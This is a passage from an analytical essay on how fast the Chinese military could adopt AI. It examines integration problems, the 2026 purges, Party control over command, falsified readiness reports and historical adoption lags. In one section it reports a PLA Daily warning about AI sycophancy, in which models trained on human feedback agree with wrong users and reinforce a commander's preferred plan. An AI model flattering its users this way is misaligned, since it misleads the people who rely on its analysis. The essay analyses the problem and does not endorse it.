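The Chinese military's criticism of itself goes well beyond the five incapables. Jones and colleagues used "peace disease" as their title, a Chinese military phrase for the bad habits of an army that has not fought for a long time. China's last major war was against Vietnam in 1979. *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026) quotes the CSIS judgement that China did relatively poorly in that war, and a complaint that even the military's training lacks the "smell of gunpowder".

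Blasko (2019), a retired US Army officer, testified that such criticisms had grown in scope and frequency under Xi. He thought they cast doubt on whether Chinese leaders were confident of beating a modern enemy. That inference is reasonable, but the criticisms are better evidence that a problem exists than of how large it is, because a leader who wants to push through reforms also has a reason to publicize faults, and an army that raises its standards will find more of them.

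The CSET study has similar limits. Bresnick read 130 articles on military AI and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA affiliates wrote only 20 of these, and 16 came from the defence industry. Many of the writers wouldn't have known about the PLA's best systems, and those who did could hardly have described them in a journal. Bresnick also treated recommendations as signs of weakness, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. That is sensible, but an engineer who calls for better data standards may want funding to research them. Bresnick does not claim that the experts' perceptions match reality.

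The articles are also old. The newest were published in December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Language models can now do some of the chores the authors complained about, such as reading scanned paper records, converting data from one format to another and writing software to connect two databases. The PLA has since put a new force in charge of its networks, and its units have published thousands of requests for AI products.

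Wang and colleagues provide a partial check on whether this has helped, because their sources date from January 2024 to July 2025. PLA researchers were still writing about scarce and poorly integrated data. They also wanted better communication between unmanned systems, sensors and services, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the problem is far from solved. Complaints that persist this long probably reflect a real problem. But researchers in any country write about unsolved problems, so their journals would contain such complaints anyway, and Wang and colleagues often worked from an abstract alone.

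Wang and colleagues found stronger evidence in the difference between support and combat uses of AI. Units in several parts of China reported using AI to manage supplies, and there were many accounts of AI in education and simulated training. For faster targeting decisions and AI systems that cooperate in combat, they found only conceptual discussion, with no concrete applications or published results. Secrecy could explain part of the difference, since Chinese media rarely describe new weapons as openly as logistics. Still, PLA newspapers praised AI targeting in theory, so one might have expected them to report at least one success.

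Bresnick notes that the US military seems to face problems similar to China's with trustworthy AI, data and secure networks, and most of the Chinese experts thought the United States was ahead. Some wrote that the United States had postponed a larger expansion of its unmanned forces because its existing systems didn't work together well enough. China's weaknesses widen the fielding gap only where they are worse than American ones, which may be the case for combat data, sensors and common standards.

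### Whether the PLA expects too much of AI

In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, looked for signs of overconfidence in about 370 articles on military theory that the PLA's official newspaper, PLA Daily, published in 2023. Takagi found that 132 discussed intelligentization. Forty dealt with AI in military decisions, 27 with unmanned weapons, 14 with influencing people's thinking and only 10 with awareness of the battlefield.

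PLA Daily's writers were thus far more interested in the joint staff's decision than in the sensor data behind it. Wang and colleagues think existing AI is better suited to working with the data than to making the decision. They think it can already help to identify and classify targets, but doubt that it can take over complex tactical decisions, because it lacks a robust model of how the world works. Their doubt applies to the models of late 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. But a better AI model would still need the sensor data, so the newspaper's priorities remain odd.

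Some of the articles describe three phases of development. AI first helps commanders think, for example by finding past wars that resemble the present one. Next it drafts whole operational plans from a commander's guidance. Finally it dominates decisions from planning through to combat. One argument for expecting the last phase is that AI has already outscored most people in law and biology examinations. Another is that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, beat an earlier program that had learned from human games. Go is an awkward comparison because both players see the whole board and the rules never change, whereas a theatre commander sees only what the sensors and networks deliver.

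The same newspaper also printed many warnings about biased training data, enemy deception, weapons that escape control and the difficulty of labelling intercepted communications. Takagi concludes that the PLA understands the limits of AI well but is betting that AI will create new forms of war in which many of the old problems no longer matter. One article compares those problems to the horse manure that once covered London's streets, which seemed an insoluble problem until cars replaced horses.

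The comparison works for some military problems. If drones replace pilots, for instance, a shortage of pilots matters less. But the comparison doesn't work for the lack of shared data, because AI makes shared data more important.

Takagi warns that theories which expect a single technology to win wars have usually failed, such as the 1920s belief that bombers alone could force a country to surrender. But Takagi also warns the United States against complacency. In 1940 France had more and better tanks than Germany but lost quickly, because the Germans had developed a better way of organizing and using theirs. This example is a reason to take the PLA seriously, but it also shows why integration matters so much, since organization is the PLA's weaker side.

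High expectations could still speed up adoption. Officers who believe that AI will decide the next war will find money for it and tolerate early failures. They may also deploy systems that don't work yet.

### How quickly the PLA reorganizes

The PLA's two large reorganizations of the past decade are a rough measure of how fast it can change. The first created the Strategic Support Force at the end of 2015 and the theatre commands in 2016. The Strategic Support Force brought together space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare. In the second reorganization, in April 2024, the leadership dissolved that force and divided its work among the Aerospace Force, the Cyberspace Force and the Information Support Force.

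The Party can evidently abolish a large military organization by decree, and few democracies could do this as abruptly. This supports the idea that authoritarian governments can move faster. If Xi wanted a single office to control all military AI, he could probably have one within months.

Getting people to work together in a new structure takes much longer than setting it up. Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, still described the PLA as on the way to joint operations nine years after it set up the theatre commands. A year later, Jones and colleagues expected the new commands to improve joint warfare, but thought deeper changes in culture and command methods would need continuous effort. They concluded that the PLA would probably struggle with joint operations in a major war. After ten years, the PLA hasn't finished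 this transition, but it could use AI with whatever level of cooperation the services have reached.

Reorganizing can also cause delays. The Strategic Support Force lasted a little over eight years, and its end suggests that the leadership was dissatisfied with it. If one of its offices ordered a data system in early 2024, that system had a new owner by the summer, possibly with different plans and security rules. The new arrangement may well be better for AI, since Xi gave the Information Support Force a central role in planning, building and running the military's network system. But its staff first had to sort out who was responsible for what.

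The new force is also training its own specialists. In June 2025 the PLA announced an Information Support Force Engineering University, with ten degree subjects, including big data and data links. The university took over an existing college, so it already had teachers and students. But if its degrees take four years, the first class to enter under the new name, in autumn 2025, will graduate in 2029, after most of the events in *AI 2027*.

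### Evidence of progress

Even the PLA's critics agree that it is improving. Jones and colleagues studied its weaknesses because they thought other analysts dwelt too much on its strengths, yet they find that China has become more capable in almost every area. They base this partly on interviews with military personnel from the United States, Taiwan, Japan, India and other countries who have encountered the PLA directly. These people are well placed to judge how Chinese ships and aircraft behave, but they can't observe how a joint headquarters works.

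American officials describe China's military exercises as increasingly demanding. In 2024 China "tested essential components" of its options for invading Taiwan, according to the Pentagon report quoted in Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). Its forces practised hitting targets at sea and on land, attacking American forces in the Pacific and closing ports. Deseret News (2026) reported that the PLA held two more days of exercises off Taiwan at the end of December 2025.

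Chinese military activity in the western Pacific rose sharply enough in October and November 2026 to make headlines, but Yang (2026), in *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, thinks it was probably several overlapping operations rather than one coordinated exercise. Running several operations at once takes ships, fuel and trained crews, so the surge is still a sign of strength. However, we can learn little from it about how well the services operate together, such as whether a naval radar can guide another service's missile.

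Exercises help the PLA with AI by producing data. Sensors record how Chinese units move and communicate, and sometimes how American, Japanese and Taiwanese forces respond. Wang and colleagues consider exercises and real deployments the best way for the PLA to overcome its shortage of data. As its services train together more often under realistic conditions, the complaints in Bresnick's articles will apply less.

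The records have to be accurate, however. Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates, fabricated maintenance logs and false reports of proficiency among the effects of corruption. A model trained on fabricated logs will predict breakdowns badly, even if its algorithm is good. An experienced officer may know which brigade exaggerates and allow for it, but correcting a model's data requires independent sensor readings or inspections.

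The PLA has made its most visible progress with uncrewed systems. The military parade of 3 September 2025 included "unmanned intelligent forces", and official media advertised how much AI the equipment used. A parade shows only that the equipment exists and can move along a known route. Somewhat better evidence came in January 2026, when state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology had let one operator control more than 200 drones. The drones flew in formation and divided up tasks such as watching several targets. Wang and colleagues nevertheless consider Chinese swarms to be still in development, and it isn't known how well this one would work under jamming.

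China can also learn from other countries' wars. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how the PLA turns observations of drone warfare in Ukraine into training, purchases, hardware and changes to its units. This should improve the PLA's drones, but watching a war doesn't give its headquarters practice in running one.

In its newest report on the PLA, from December 2025, the Pentagon is cautiously impressed. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, sums up the report's theme as simultaneous disruption and progress, in which purges have not stopped China's advance towards its 2027 goals. The Pentagon also thinks China has been catching up in generative AI, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs*. But the report covers events only to the start of 2025, according to The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows,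 according to Pentagon report*, so it can't be used to judge how well the PLA has integrated the models it has sought since then.

Nobody can know how all of this would work in a war. RAND (2025), an American research institute, calls the results of studying Chinese doctrine, training and exercises "mixed at best". The PLA has an ambitious doctrine of joint warfare and has done well in missions such as counterpiracy patrols and disaster relief, but it has not tested the doctrine in a recent war. RAND notes that many experts overestimated Russia before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, partly because its weapons impressed them. Timothy Heath, a China specialist at RAND, says the PLA spends up to 40% of its training time on political topics, according to Egypt Independent. Russia's example is a good reason to give little weight to displays of weapons, but analysts who rely on it too heavily could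 underestimate China.

### Which uses can do without joint operations

The weaknesses above matter a great deal for firing a missile at a moving destroyer, but hardly at all for a cyber unit, a translation office or a warehouse. In those three settings, the integration stage mostly involves connecting a model to systems that one organization already controls.

*The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) similarly finds that the purges are likely to hinder the Central Military Commission and the theatre commands in large, complex joint operations, but should have little effect on ordinary fighting units. The purges may therefore delay AI projects that need agreement between several headquarters until new generals are appointed, without disrupting projects inside a single brigade.

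The table sorts the main uses by how much they depend on other services. The delays are rough judgements of how long each use would take to become routine once a suitable model is available, excluding any extra time for permission.

| Use | What it needs from other services | Public evidence | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Very little | A July 2026 request for DeepSeek in cyber training | Weeks to months |
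| Analysing public information | Very little | Contractors sell tools and update them with new models | Months |
| Supplies and maintenance | Some records from other units | Army, navy and air force units report AI in warehouses (Wang and colleagues) | Months to a year or two, longer where records are false |
| Drones within one service | Shared airspace and radio frequencies | The parade and the test with 200 drones | One to three years |
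| Planning strikes on fixed targets | Maps and target lists, which staff can prepare in advance | Requests for decision-support tools | One to three years |
| Striking moving targets across services | Live data, common formats, a joint staff and a network that survives attack | Only conceptual discussion (Wang and colleagues) | Several years |

Fixed targets are a separate case because they don't move. The services can spend months agreeing on an airfield's coordinates and on who will attack it, and AI can improve the plan without live data. A surprise attack that begins with airfields, ports and radar stations would therefore avoid some of the PLA's worst problems. Those problems would return once the surviving ships and aircraft started to move.

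The PLA could also work around its weaknesses. A navy ship might use its own drone to find a target and its own missile to hit it, which would keep the whole chain inside one service but give it a shorter range and a narrower view. Or the leadership could connect the Eastern Theatre Command first, give it the best staff and chips, and leave the rest of the country for later. For a war over Taiwan, the delay in that one command would matter more than the average delay across the PLA. The command's forces would still have to train together on the new system, and they would depend on satellites and networks that Beijing controls.

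The PLA's present weaknesses therefore cast little doubt on the four-month delay in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* if the delay covers only hacking, intelligence reports and supply planning. If it also covers joint targeting, the AI would have to fix within four months problems that the theatre commands have been working on since 2016.

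## How Party control over command affects the use of AI

The last of the four stages of adoption is permission to rely on a system. In the PLA, this decision is partly political, because the Party has organized its army so that no general can command much of it alone. Using an AI system to pick targets or move forces gives some of that command to the system and to whoever configures it.

### The chairman, the committees and the commissars

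A rule called the Chairman Responsibility System gives Xi the right to make all military decisions. But Chinese leaders since Deng have usually left military affairs to the generals in exchange for their political loyalty, a bargain scholars call "conditional compliance". In *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, Saunders, who directs a centre on the Chinese military at the US National Defense University, explains that Xi claimed more power than this bargain allowed but mostly kept to it. For instance, Xi let each part of the force have its usual share of promotions. Saunders thinks the latest purges may have ended the bargain.

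One-man rule can settle a big question quickly. If Xi decided that missile brigades could fire at targets chosen by software, no legislature or court would stop him. But adoption also requires hundreds of smaller decisions about which unit may trust which system for which job, and Xi can't make them all. Saunders calls high-level attention the scarcest resource in government. Officers who don't know what Xi wants may refer these decisions to their superiors and wait.

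Below the chairman, a unit's Party committee decides major issues, and letting software choose targets would probably count as one. Commanders may act alone only in an emergency, but AI could make much of a war count as an emergency. If a missile has to launch within six minutes of a satellite photographing a destroyer, the committee has no time to meet. It could instead approve rules in advance for which ships the software may select and how certain the identification must be. These rules would take time to write and agree on, but once approved they would hardly slow a strike.

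Commissars don't necessarily slow an army down. *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge 2016) describes how North Vietnam put some kind of political officer even in small units. These officers competed with commanders for power in the early 1960s, but as the war escalated the commanders became more powerful, and political officers were careful not to interfere in combat decisions. The PLA's commissars have equal standing with commanders, so China would have to change its rules, or quietly ignore them, to get the same result.

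The PLA seems to be debating how much freedom commanders should have. In *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal*, Tang examines recent PLA Daily articles about how well front-line commanders carry out their superiors' intentions. Tang thinks the articles show that senior officers are worried about how to balance commanders' autonomy with political control. If the PLA is still unsure how much to trust its commanders, it will probably hesitate to let them delegate decisions to AI.

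Promotion also depends partly on loyalty. *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?* (Wuthnow, 2026) cites political scientist Daniel Mattingly's analysis of 12,000 promotions, which found that under Xi, connections to the commission's vice chairmen have mattered much less, while professional qualifications and loyalty to Xi have mattered more. But *Why Xi's Search for Loyalty is Strangling the PLA's Effectiveness* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) predicts that the emphasis on loyalty will make the PLA less effective, because modern commanders need professional autonomy.

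How far a loyal but nervous officer would rely on an AI system depends on whether superiors punish people for trusting it or for ignoring it. Such an officer might refuse to follow its advice, because blaming the software would be a poor defence after a strike on the wrong ship. But if Beijing had approved the software, overruling it could be the riskier choice.

### The removals of 2026

On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced that Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, two members of the Central Military Commission, were under investigation for suspected serious violations of Party discipline and the law (Jiang, *Senior military officials under investigation*, 2026). Zhang was a vice chairman of the commission and the PLA's most senior officer, and Liu ran the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. A PLA Daily editorial accused them of having "undermined the party's absolute leadership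 over the military" but gave no specific charges. The national legislature formally dismissed both men from their state posts on 28 August (Caixin, *China Removes Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli From Top Military Posts*, 2026).

Xi had already removed several others. CSIS's *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* counts six current or former commission members purged since about 2023, including two former defence ministers. The only remaining member besides Xi is Zhang Shengmin, a vice chairman who made his career in discipline inspection (the Party's internal policing) and has never commanded troops in the field.

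NPR's *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026) reported in July that two newly promoted generals could be in line for seats on the Central Military Commission. They were Wang Gang, the air force commander, and Zhang Shuguang, the new head of the commission's discipline inspectors. The Strategist's *With the promotion of new generals, Xi prioritises internal control* took the promotions as a sign that internal control matters most to Xi. The commission's membership had not changed by October, when the Party's Central Committee promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) still described him as the only commission member besides Xi.

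Two months before that meeting, Jaehwan Lim (2026) pointed out in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that Xi could refill the commission at a single such meeting. (Lim is a professor at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, not the Singaporean major who wrote about commissars.) Lim inferred that Xi found the vacancies acceptable, either because he thought political reliability was worth the damage or because he thought the commission had become largely ceremonial now that he and his personal staff ran things. Xi has since passed up one opportunity to refill it, which strengthens the inference. NPR expects a new commission in autumn 2027, when the current one's term ends.

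Lower posts are filling faster. In August, according to Lim, full generals led only the Eastern and Central Theatre Commands, and by one estimate barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts had permanent holders. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) also described many senior officers as acting or unconfirmed. The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) reported that by 7 November observers had identified new theatre commanders from their insignia and seats at a meeting in Beijing.

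The vacancies could delay the PLA's adoption of AI because somebody has to write the rules for how theatre commands use it, and acting officers have little reason to sign anything controversial. A commission that takes over in autumn 2027 would start at about the time OpenBrain's committee votes in *AI 2027*, and would have only a few months to settle in before superhuman AI reaches China in that scenario. Saunders thinks the PLA may nevertheless improve in the medium term as younger officers with more experience of joint operations move up. These officers may also be more comfortable with AI.

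### Why Xi removed so many generals

Xi's reason for purging generals affects what he would want from AI. If he purges them because they were corrupt or slow to prepare for war, he will probably welcome software that makes the army fight better, but if he fears they could turn on him, he may worry about a more capable army.

Wuthnow studied the careers of 43 senior officers whom the Pentagon listed as purged between 2023 and December 2025. They came from the navy, the Rocket Force and several other organizations, and most were operational commanders with decades of experience. Wuthnow compares four explanations: a clean-up of one corrupt sector, a fight between factions, an attempt by Xi to secure his power, and a broad drive to make the PLA ready for war. The drive for readiness fits best, because many of the 43 had no evident career ties to each other or to the supposed faction leaders.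 An attempt by Xi to secure his power fits the case of Zhang Youxia better, since Zhang was a powerful general close to Xi and one of the last two commission members with operational expertise.

Career records are good evidence that the purges didn't target a single faction, but they don't show what Xi was thinking, and he may have had more than one motive. Wuthnow thinks the purges have probably set back the readiness they were meant to improve, and China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Corruption in the People's Liberation Army* notes that they leave Xi with even less military advice.

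### What PLA Daily prints about AI and commanders

Lim's study is the most systematic evidence on the PLA's official position. Lim collected more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected about 57,000 on AI, command or Party control. Lim then searched their full text for Chinese keywords and nearby phrases, rather than having a person or an AI classifier sort the articles one by one. An article counted as asserting the commander's authority if it explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human, with wording such as "the commander decides".

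| Articles per year | 2018 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Also assert the human commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Share of AI articles that assert it | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

The last row, calculated from Lim's counts, makes the rise less dramatic. If the share had stayed at its 2018 level, there would have been about 117 articles asserting human authority in 2025, so growing coverage of AI accounts for about two-thirds of the increase. The number of articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, growing nearly as much as the number asserting human authority. The paper has therefore kept repeating the message as interest in AI grew, but it isn't stressing it much more than before. Lim's main conclusion still holds, because it depends on the message not fading while enthusiasm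 for AI rose.

The argument has also stayed the same: AI may process information and suggest options, but only a human can bear responsibility for war. Lim found that articles defended human command in operational terms well over 20 times as often as in terms of Party control. But in the PLA the two justifications are hard to separate. An officer who wants to protect the profession from political interference could use the same language as one worried about algorithms.

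*PLA Daily* is the Central Military Commission's newspaper, and its editors print nothing without authorization. Most of its readers are serving soldiers and armed police, according to a note accompanying *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a translation of one of its articles from January 2025. Keyword counts can therefore show what the leadership is willing to tell its troops over many years, but not what officers privately believe or how units use AI. Counting keywords also doesn't distinguish a passing slogan from a carefully argued essay.

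The official position also leaves a lot of room for automation. PLA writers distinguish a human "in the loop", who approves each action, from one "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene, and one "out of the loop". A headquarters facing hundreds of targets will be slow if an officer has to approve every missile, but it can be very fast if the software fires unless somebody stops it, and the commander still formally has the final say. DT Next reports a PLA Daily formula, "humans plan and AI executes", which keeps strategy with people but could leave a large part of the fighting to machines.

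In a commentary about the war in Iran, the same newspaper said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point" and urged the PLA to integrate AI faster, Liu reported in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*. Researchers can go further with AI than military units can. Chen described in the South China Morning Post how scientists at a college of the PLA's National Defence University built an "AI commander" with supreme authority over all the services in computer war games. They confined it to the laboratory because China forbids AI to lead its forces. If that rule changed, the PLA would already have some experience with such a system, though only in simulation.

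### False reports and flattering machines

Corruption already leaves false records in the data for military AI, and fear of superiors can add more. Suppose a brigade has 100 missile launchers, of which 60 work, but its commander has seen superiors disappear and reports that 90 work. A planning system that uses this report will assign targets to 30 launchers that can't fire. The error could be harder to notice because the plan may look precise, with a time and a target for every missile.

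The leadership knows that units make such reports. At the end of 2025 the commission issued disciplinary rules against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". The number of PLA Daily articles mentioning "data fabrication" rose from six in all of 2025 to 24 in the first half of 2026. The numbers are small, and the increase may reflect a campaign against fabrication more than a rise in fabrication.

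Lim also found about 340 articles that connect AI with training data or its quality, including nine in 2018 and 77 in 2025. Their writers discuss skewed samples and models that score well in tests but fail in the field. None of the articles Lim searched says that the purges give officers a reason to lie and that those lies end up in military AI. Lim tried several combinations of keywords and found only discussions of civilian fraud, enemy manipulation and technical faults.

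Lim gives two possible reasons for this silence. PLA writers may see the problem but be unable to publish it, since that would mean blaming Xi's campaign, or they may not see it at all. The first seems more likely, because the writers understand both false reporting and bad data, and connecting the two takes only a short step. Lim argues that even a problem writers see but can't publish would be harmful, because the PLA couldn't debate it in its press. The PLA could still discuss it in classified meetings.

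The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* makes a broader version of the argument. It argues that intelligence officers avoid contradicting their leaders, so planning tools trained on their reports could make China overconfident about a war over Taiwan. The article compares this with Russia's misjudgement of Ukraine but presents no evidence from a PLA dataset. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, expects the fall of Zhang and Liu to spread mistrust and anxiety through the party-state, which would give people more reason to tell superiors what they want to hear.

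False readiness reports affect only some AI systems. Lim points out that a model looking for ships in satellite images or submarines in sonar data doesn't depend on these reports. Decision-support tools do when they use personnel records, supply data and the claimed condition of units, so the tools that might make up for weak commanders are among those most exposed to false reports.

PLA writers are more open about flattery by the AI itself. In June 2026, PLA Daily published an article on AI "sycophancy", the tendency of models to agree with users even when they are plainly wrong. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the article called this a "severe threat" to command decisions, intelligence assessments and war games. The article attributed sycophancy to the way developers train models, including with human feedback. People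 tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree. A commander who already prefers one plan may get arguments for it and hear little about the alternatives.

Subordinates' inflated reports and AI models' agreeable analysis can reinforce each other. If a general wants to believe that a landing will succeed, both will support that belief. The general may treat them as independent confirmation, even though the analysis relies on the report's numbers. Few people will challenge the general's belief in an army where contradicting a superior is dangerous.

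False reporting may also make adoption look faster than it is. Units under pressure to "intelligentize" have a reason to say they have, and an office that bought a useless system has a reason to call it a success. Chinese leaders could then believe that their forces rely on AI routinely when they mostly use it for demonstrations. Outsiders who count announced successes would make the same mistake.

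### How regimes that fear coups organize their armies

Talmadge's work helps explain why a government might keep its army from becoming too capable. Officers who can coordinate many units quickly are useful in a war but also well placed to overthrow the government. A coup can remove a leader within hours, whereas a foreign war usually leaves more time to respond. Regimes that seriously fear a coup therefore almost always guard against coups first, even when they have dangerous enemies abroad.

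South Vietnam is Talmadge's main example. Its presidents promoted loyal officers and removed competent ones, and kept the airborne troops, marines and rangers under separate chains of command so that they could use one force against another. In the first half of 1969, two-thirds of the army's manoeuvre battalions did no training. North Vietnam was also authoritarian and equally determined to control its army politically, but it promoted officers for skill, trained them hard and encouraged them to discuss failures. Its strong ruling party and lack of past coups made this less risky.

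Talmadge's theory suggests comparing the PLA with both types in four areas:

| Area | Army organized for war | Army organized to prevent coups | The PLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Skill | Loyalty; successful commanders are a threat | Both skill and loyalty to Xi count, but he has removed many experienced commanders |
| Training | Frequent, realistic and large-scale | Rare, especially near the capital | Increasingly demanding exercises |
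| Command | One commander with authority in the field | Central control and overlapping chains | Commissars share command, and the chairman can decide everything |
| Information | Units share it freely and report bad news | Little sharing; bad news is dangerous | Rules forbid false reports, but purges encourage them |

The PLA trains like an army that expects to fight, but its command arrangements are closer to those of a regime that worries about its generals. Talmadge expects single-party states to have little to fear from coups, and names China's wars in Korea in 1950 and against India in 1962 as cases that seem to fit. Personalist regimes, in which one leader dominates both the state and the army, have much more to fear. China still has a strong Party, but it moves towards personalist rule if the commission has become ceremonial. Saunders warns that constant purges might frighten generals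 into trying to remove Xi.

Talmadge tested the theory on wars fought long before modern AI. The 2016 article calls its comparison of North and South Vietnam a "plausibility probe", and *The Dictator's Army* (Talmadge 2015) applies the same framework to Iran and Iraq in the 1980s. Neither work predicts what a ruler would do with software that could take over some of an officer's job.

### Whether control slows adoption or speeds it up

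One hypothesis is that Party control over command slows adoption. A system that can direct ships, aircraft and missiles from one screen would greatly help a theatre commander, but it would also help anyone plotting a coup. Its engineers and administrators would gain power too, since they could change its instructions or lock others out. A leader worried about these risks might insist on several separate systems, each with its own approvals, much as South Vietnam's presidents kept their best troops apart. This would add to the PLA's existing integration problems.

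Party control could instead speed adoption, because a leader who distrusts officers may prefer machines. Unlike an officer, software doesn't belong to a hometown faction or have a personal following among soldiers. Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, three of the CSET researchers who studied PLA procurement, argued in a March 2026 Foreign Affairs article that China's leaders don't fully trust the PLA's chain of command and may look to AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Leaders could also use AI to monitor officers, for instance by comparing a brigade's training reports with its fuel consumption.

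Lim doubts that this substitution will work. PLA Daily has given it almost no support, so Lim thinks Xi would be imposing it on an institution that publicly rejects it. But Xi chairs the commission that owns the newspaper, so he presumably accepts its position, which makes that position weak evidence that officers would resist him. He may want to reassure commanders while he buys tools that reduce their role. Lim also argues that false reports would corrupt these tools. This objection is stronger, but it is mostly a reason to expect bad results rather than slow adoption.

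Both hypotheses could be right about different uses. Xi has good reason to speed up the adoption of AI that sends information to Beijing, checks on officers or lets headquarters direct units more closely, but less reason to speed up the adoption of AI that lets a distant brigade find and attack targets on its own. Yet the strongest argument for military AI often depends on the second kind, because a brigade may lose contact with headquarters in a war.

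The risk of a coup also varies by weapon and location. South Vietnam's 1st Division, stationed near the northern border and far from the capital, had a skilled commander and trained realistically, unlike most of the army. By the same logic, Beijing could give more autonomy to undersea drones or missile units facing Taiwan without much political risk, since they would be of little use for seizing the capital. Ground forces in the Central Theatre Command, which includes Beijing, would be the last to get more autonomy. Fear of a coup might therefore delay AI least in the forces that matter most at the start of a war over Taiwan.

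An outside threat can lead rulers to loosen their control over the army, but usually slowly. Stalin's purges badly weakened the Soviet army before the German invasion, and he loosened his control as Germany became the greater danger to his rule. In the scenarios, fear of a rival's AI leads Beijing to do the same within months. By Talmadge's argument, this is possible but optimistic, because armies keep old habits and leaders still worry about coups during a foreign crisis.

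The evidence so far is inconclusive. AI contract awards rose by about a fifth between 2023 and 2024, while Xi was removing generals, as one would expect if distrust of officers encouraged the use of machines. But AI was spreading everywhere in those years, so purchases might have grown just as much without a purge. Repeated promises to keep humans in charge fit the first hypothesis, but they would also be sensible policy for an army whose AI makes mistakes.

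Researchers could compare headquarters whose leaders Xi removed with those whose leaders stayed. If the headquarters that lost their leaders then requested more decision-support tools than the others, and later renewed and expanded them, this would support the idea that distrust speeds adoption. New rules letting Beijing's systems send orders directly to units would also support it, as would PLA Daily articles no longer promising that commanders will make the final decisions. Signs that control slows adoption would include projects that stall while waiting for political approval, separate AI networks for forces that need to fight together, and autonomous systems reaching units near Beijing later than those on the coast opposite Taiwan. Most of this would be hard to see from outside, but procurement notices and the newspaper's wording are currently public.

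## Whether superhuman AI would shorten the delay

Much of the PLA's delay in adopting AI comes from work that people do slowly, such as connecting databases, drafting rules, training staff and persuading committees. A superhuman AI could do much of this work. Writers who expect China to adopt AI within months assume it would, but scholars of military technology mostly expect adoption to take years or decades, however good the technology is.

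### Money and reorganization

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that to adopt a major military innovation, a country needs the money to buy or build the technology and a military that can change its recruiting, training or operations to suit it. This theory, called adoption-capacity theory, implies that cheap innovations that require little reorganization spread quickly, while even rich countries can fail to adopt innovations that require a lot.

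The aircraft carrier was difficult in both ways. Horowitz recounts its history in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). The British navy invented the carrier in 1918 but was committed to battleships and used its planes mainly to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realized that a carrier could be a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union later tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. By 2018, China's navy had worked on it for two decades and was only starting to become competent.

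Software is usually cheaper to spread than ships. Horowitz points out that a Reaper drone flown by an algorithm would look exactly like one flown by a remote pilot. But how hard it is for a military to reorganize depends on how it uses AI. Project Maven, an American programme to analyse drone video with AI, was fairly easy to introduce because it didn't threaten any high-status job or change how the services operated. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, could have been much more disruptive, and the US military didn't fund its production.

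The theory predicts that the PLA will quickly adopt tools that summarize reports or label images, but will be slow to adopt AI that takes decisions away from a joint staff. That fits the procurement record so far. But an organization's flexibility is hard to measure before it has tried to change. In an exchange published by H-Diplo, critics objected to Horowitz's use of age to measure the flexibility of terrorist groups and proposed size instead. The PLA is nearly a century old and has about two million people, so it looks rigid on either measure, though the US Army is even older.

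A bigger limitation is that Horowitz's 2018 article is about narrow AI, meaning systems that do one limited task, and leaves superintelligence aside. In his theory, an army must already be able to reorganize, but a superhuman AI might supply some of that ability.

### How armed forces adopted electricity

Jeffrey Ding bases his case for slow adoption on the history of general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These technologies keep improving, can be used almost everywhere and need many other changes before they become very useful. Ding writes in ChinAI that more than ten of them took a long time to spread through economies.

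Factories, for example, began to use electric generators in the 1870s, but replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. In the United States, these changes didn't raise overall productivity much until the 1920s.

Ding and Allan Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, looked for the same pattern in armed forces and found it. These are some of their dates, with the submarine for comparison:

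| Technology | First military version | First use in war | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio on British warships | 1900 | 1904–05, in the Russo-Japanese War | 1914 |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | First World War, very ineffective | 1938, in Germany |
| Electric firing of British naval guns | Early 1870s | First World War | 1914, when half the battle fleet had centrally directed firing |
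| Modern submarines | 1900 | 1904–05, in the Russo-Japanese War | 1913, in all leading navies |

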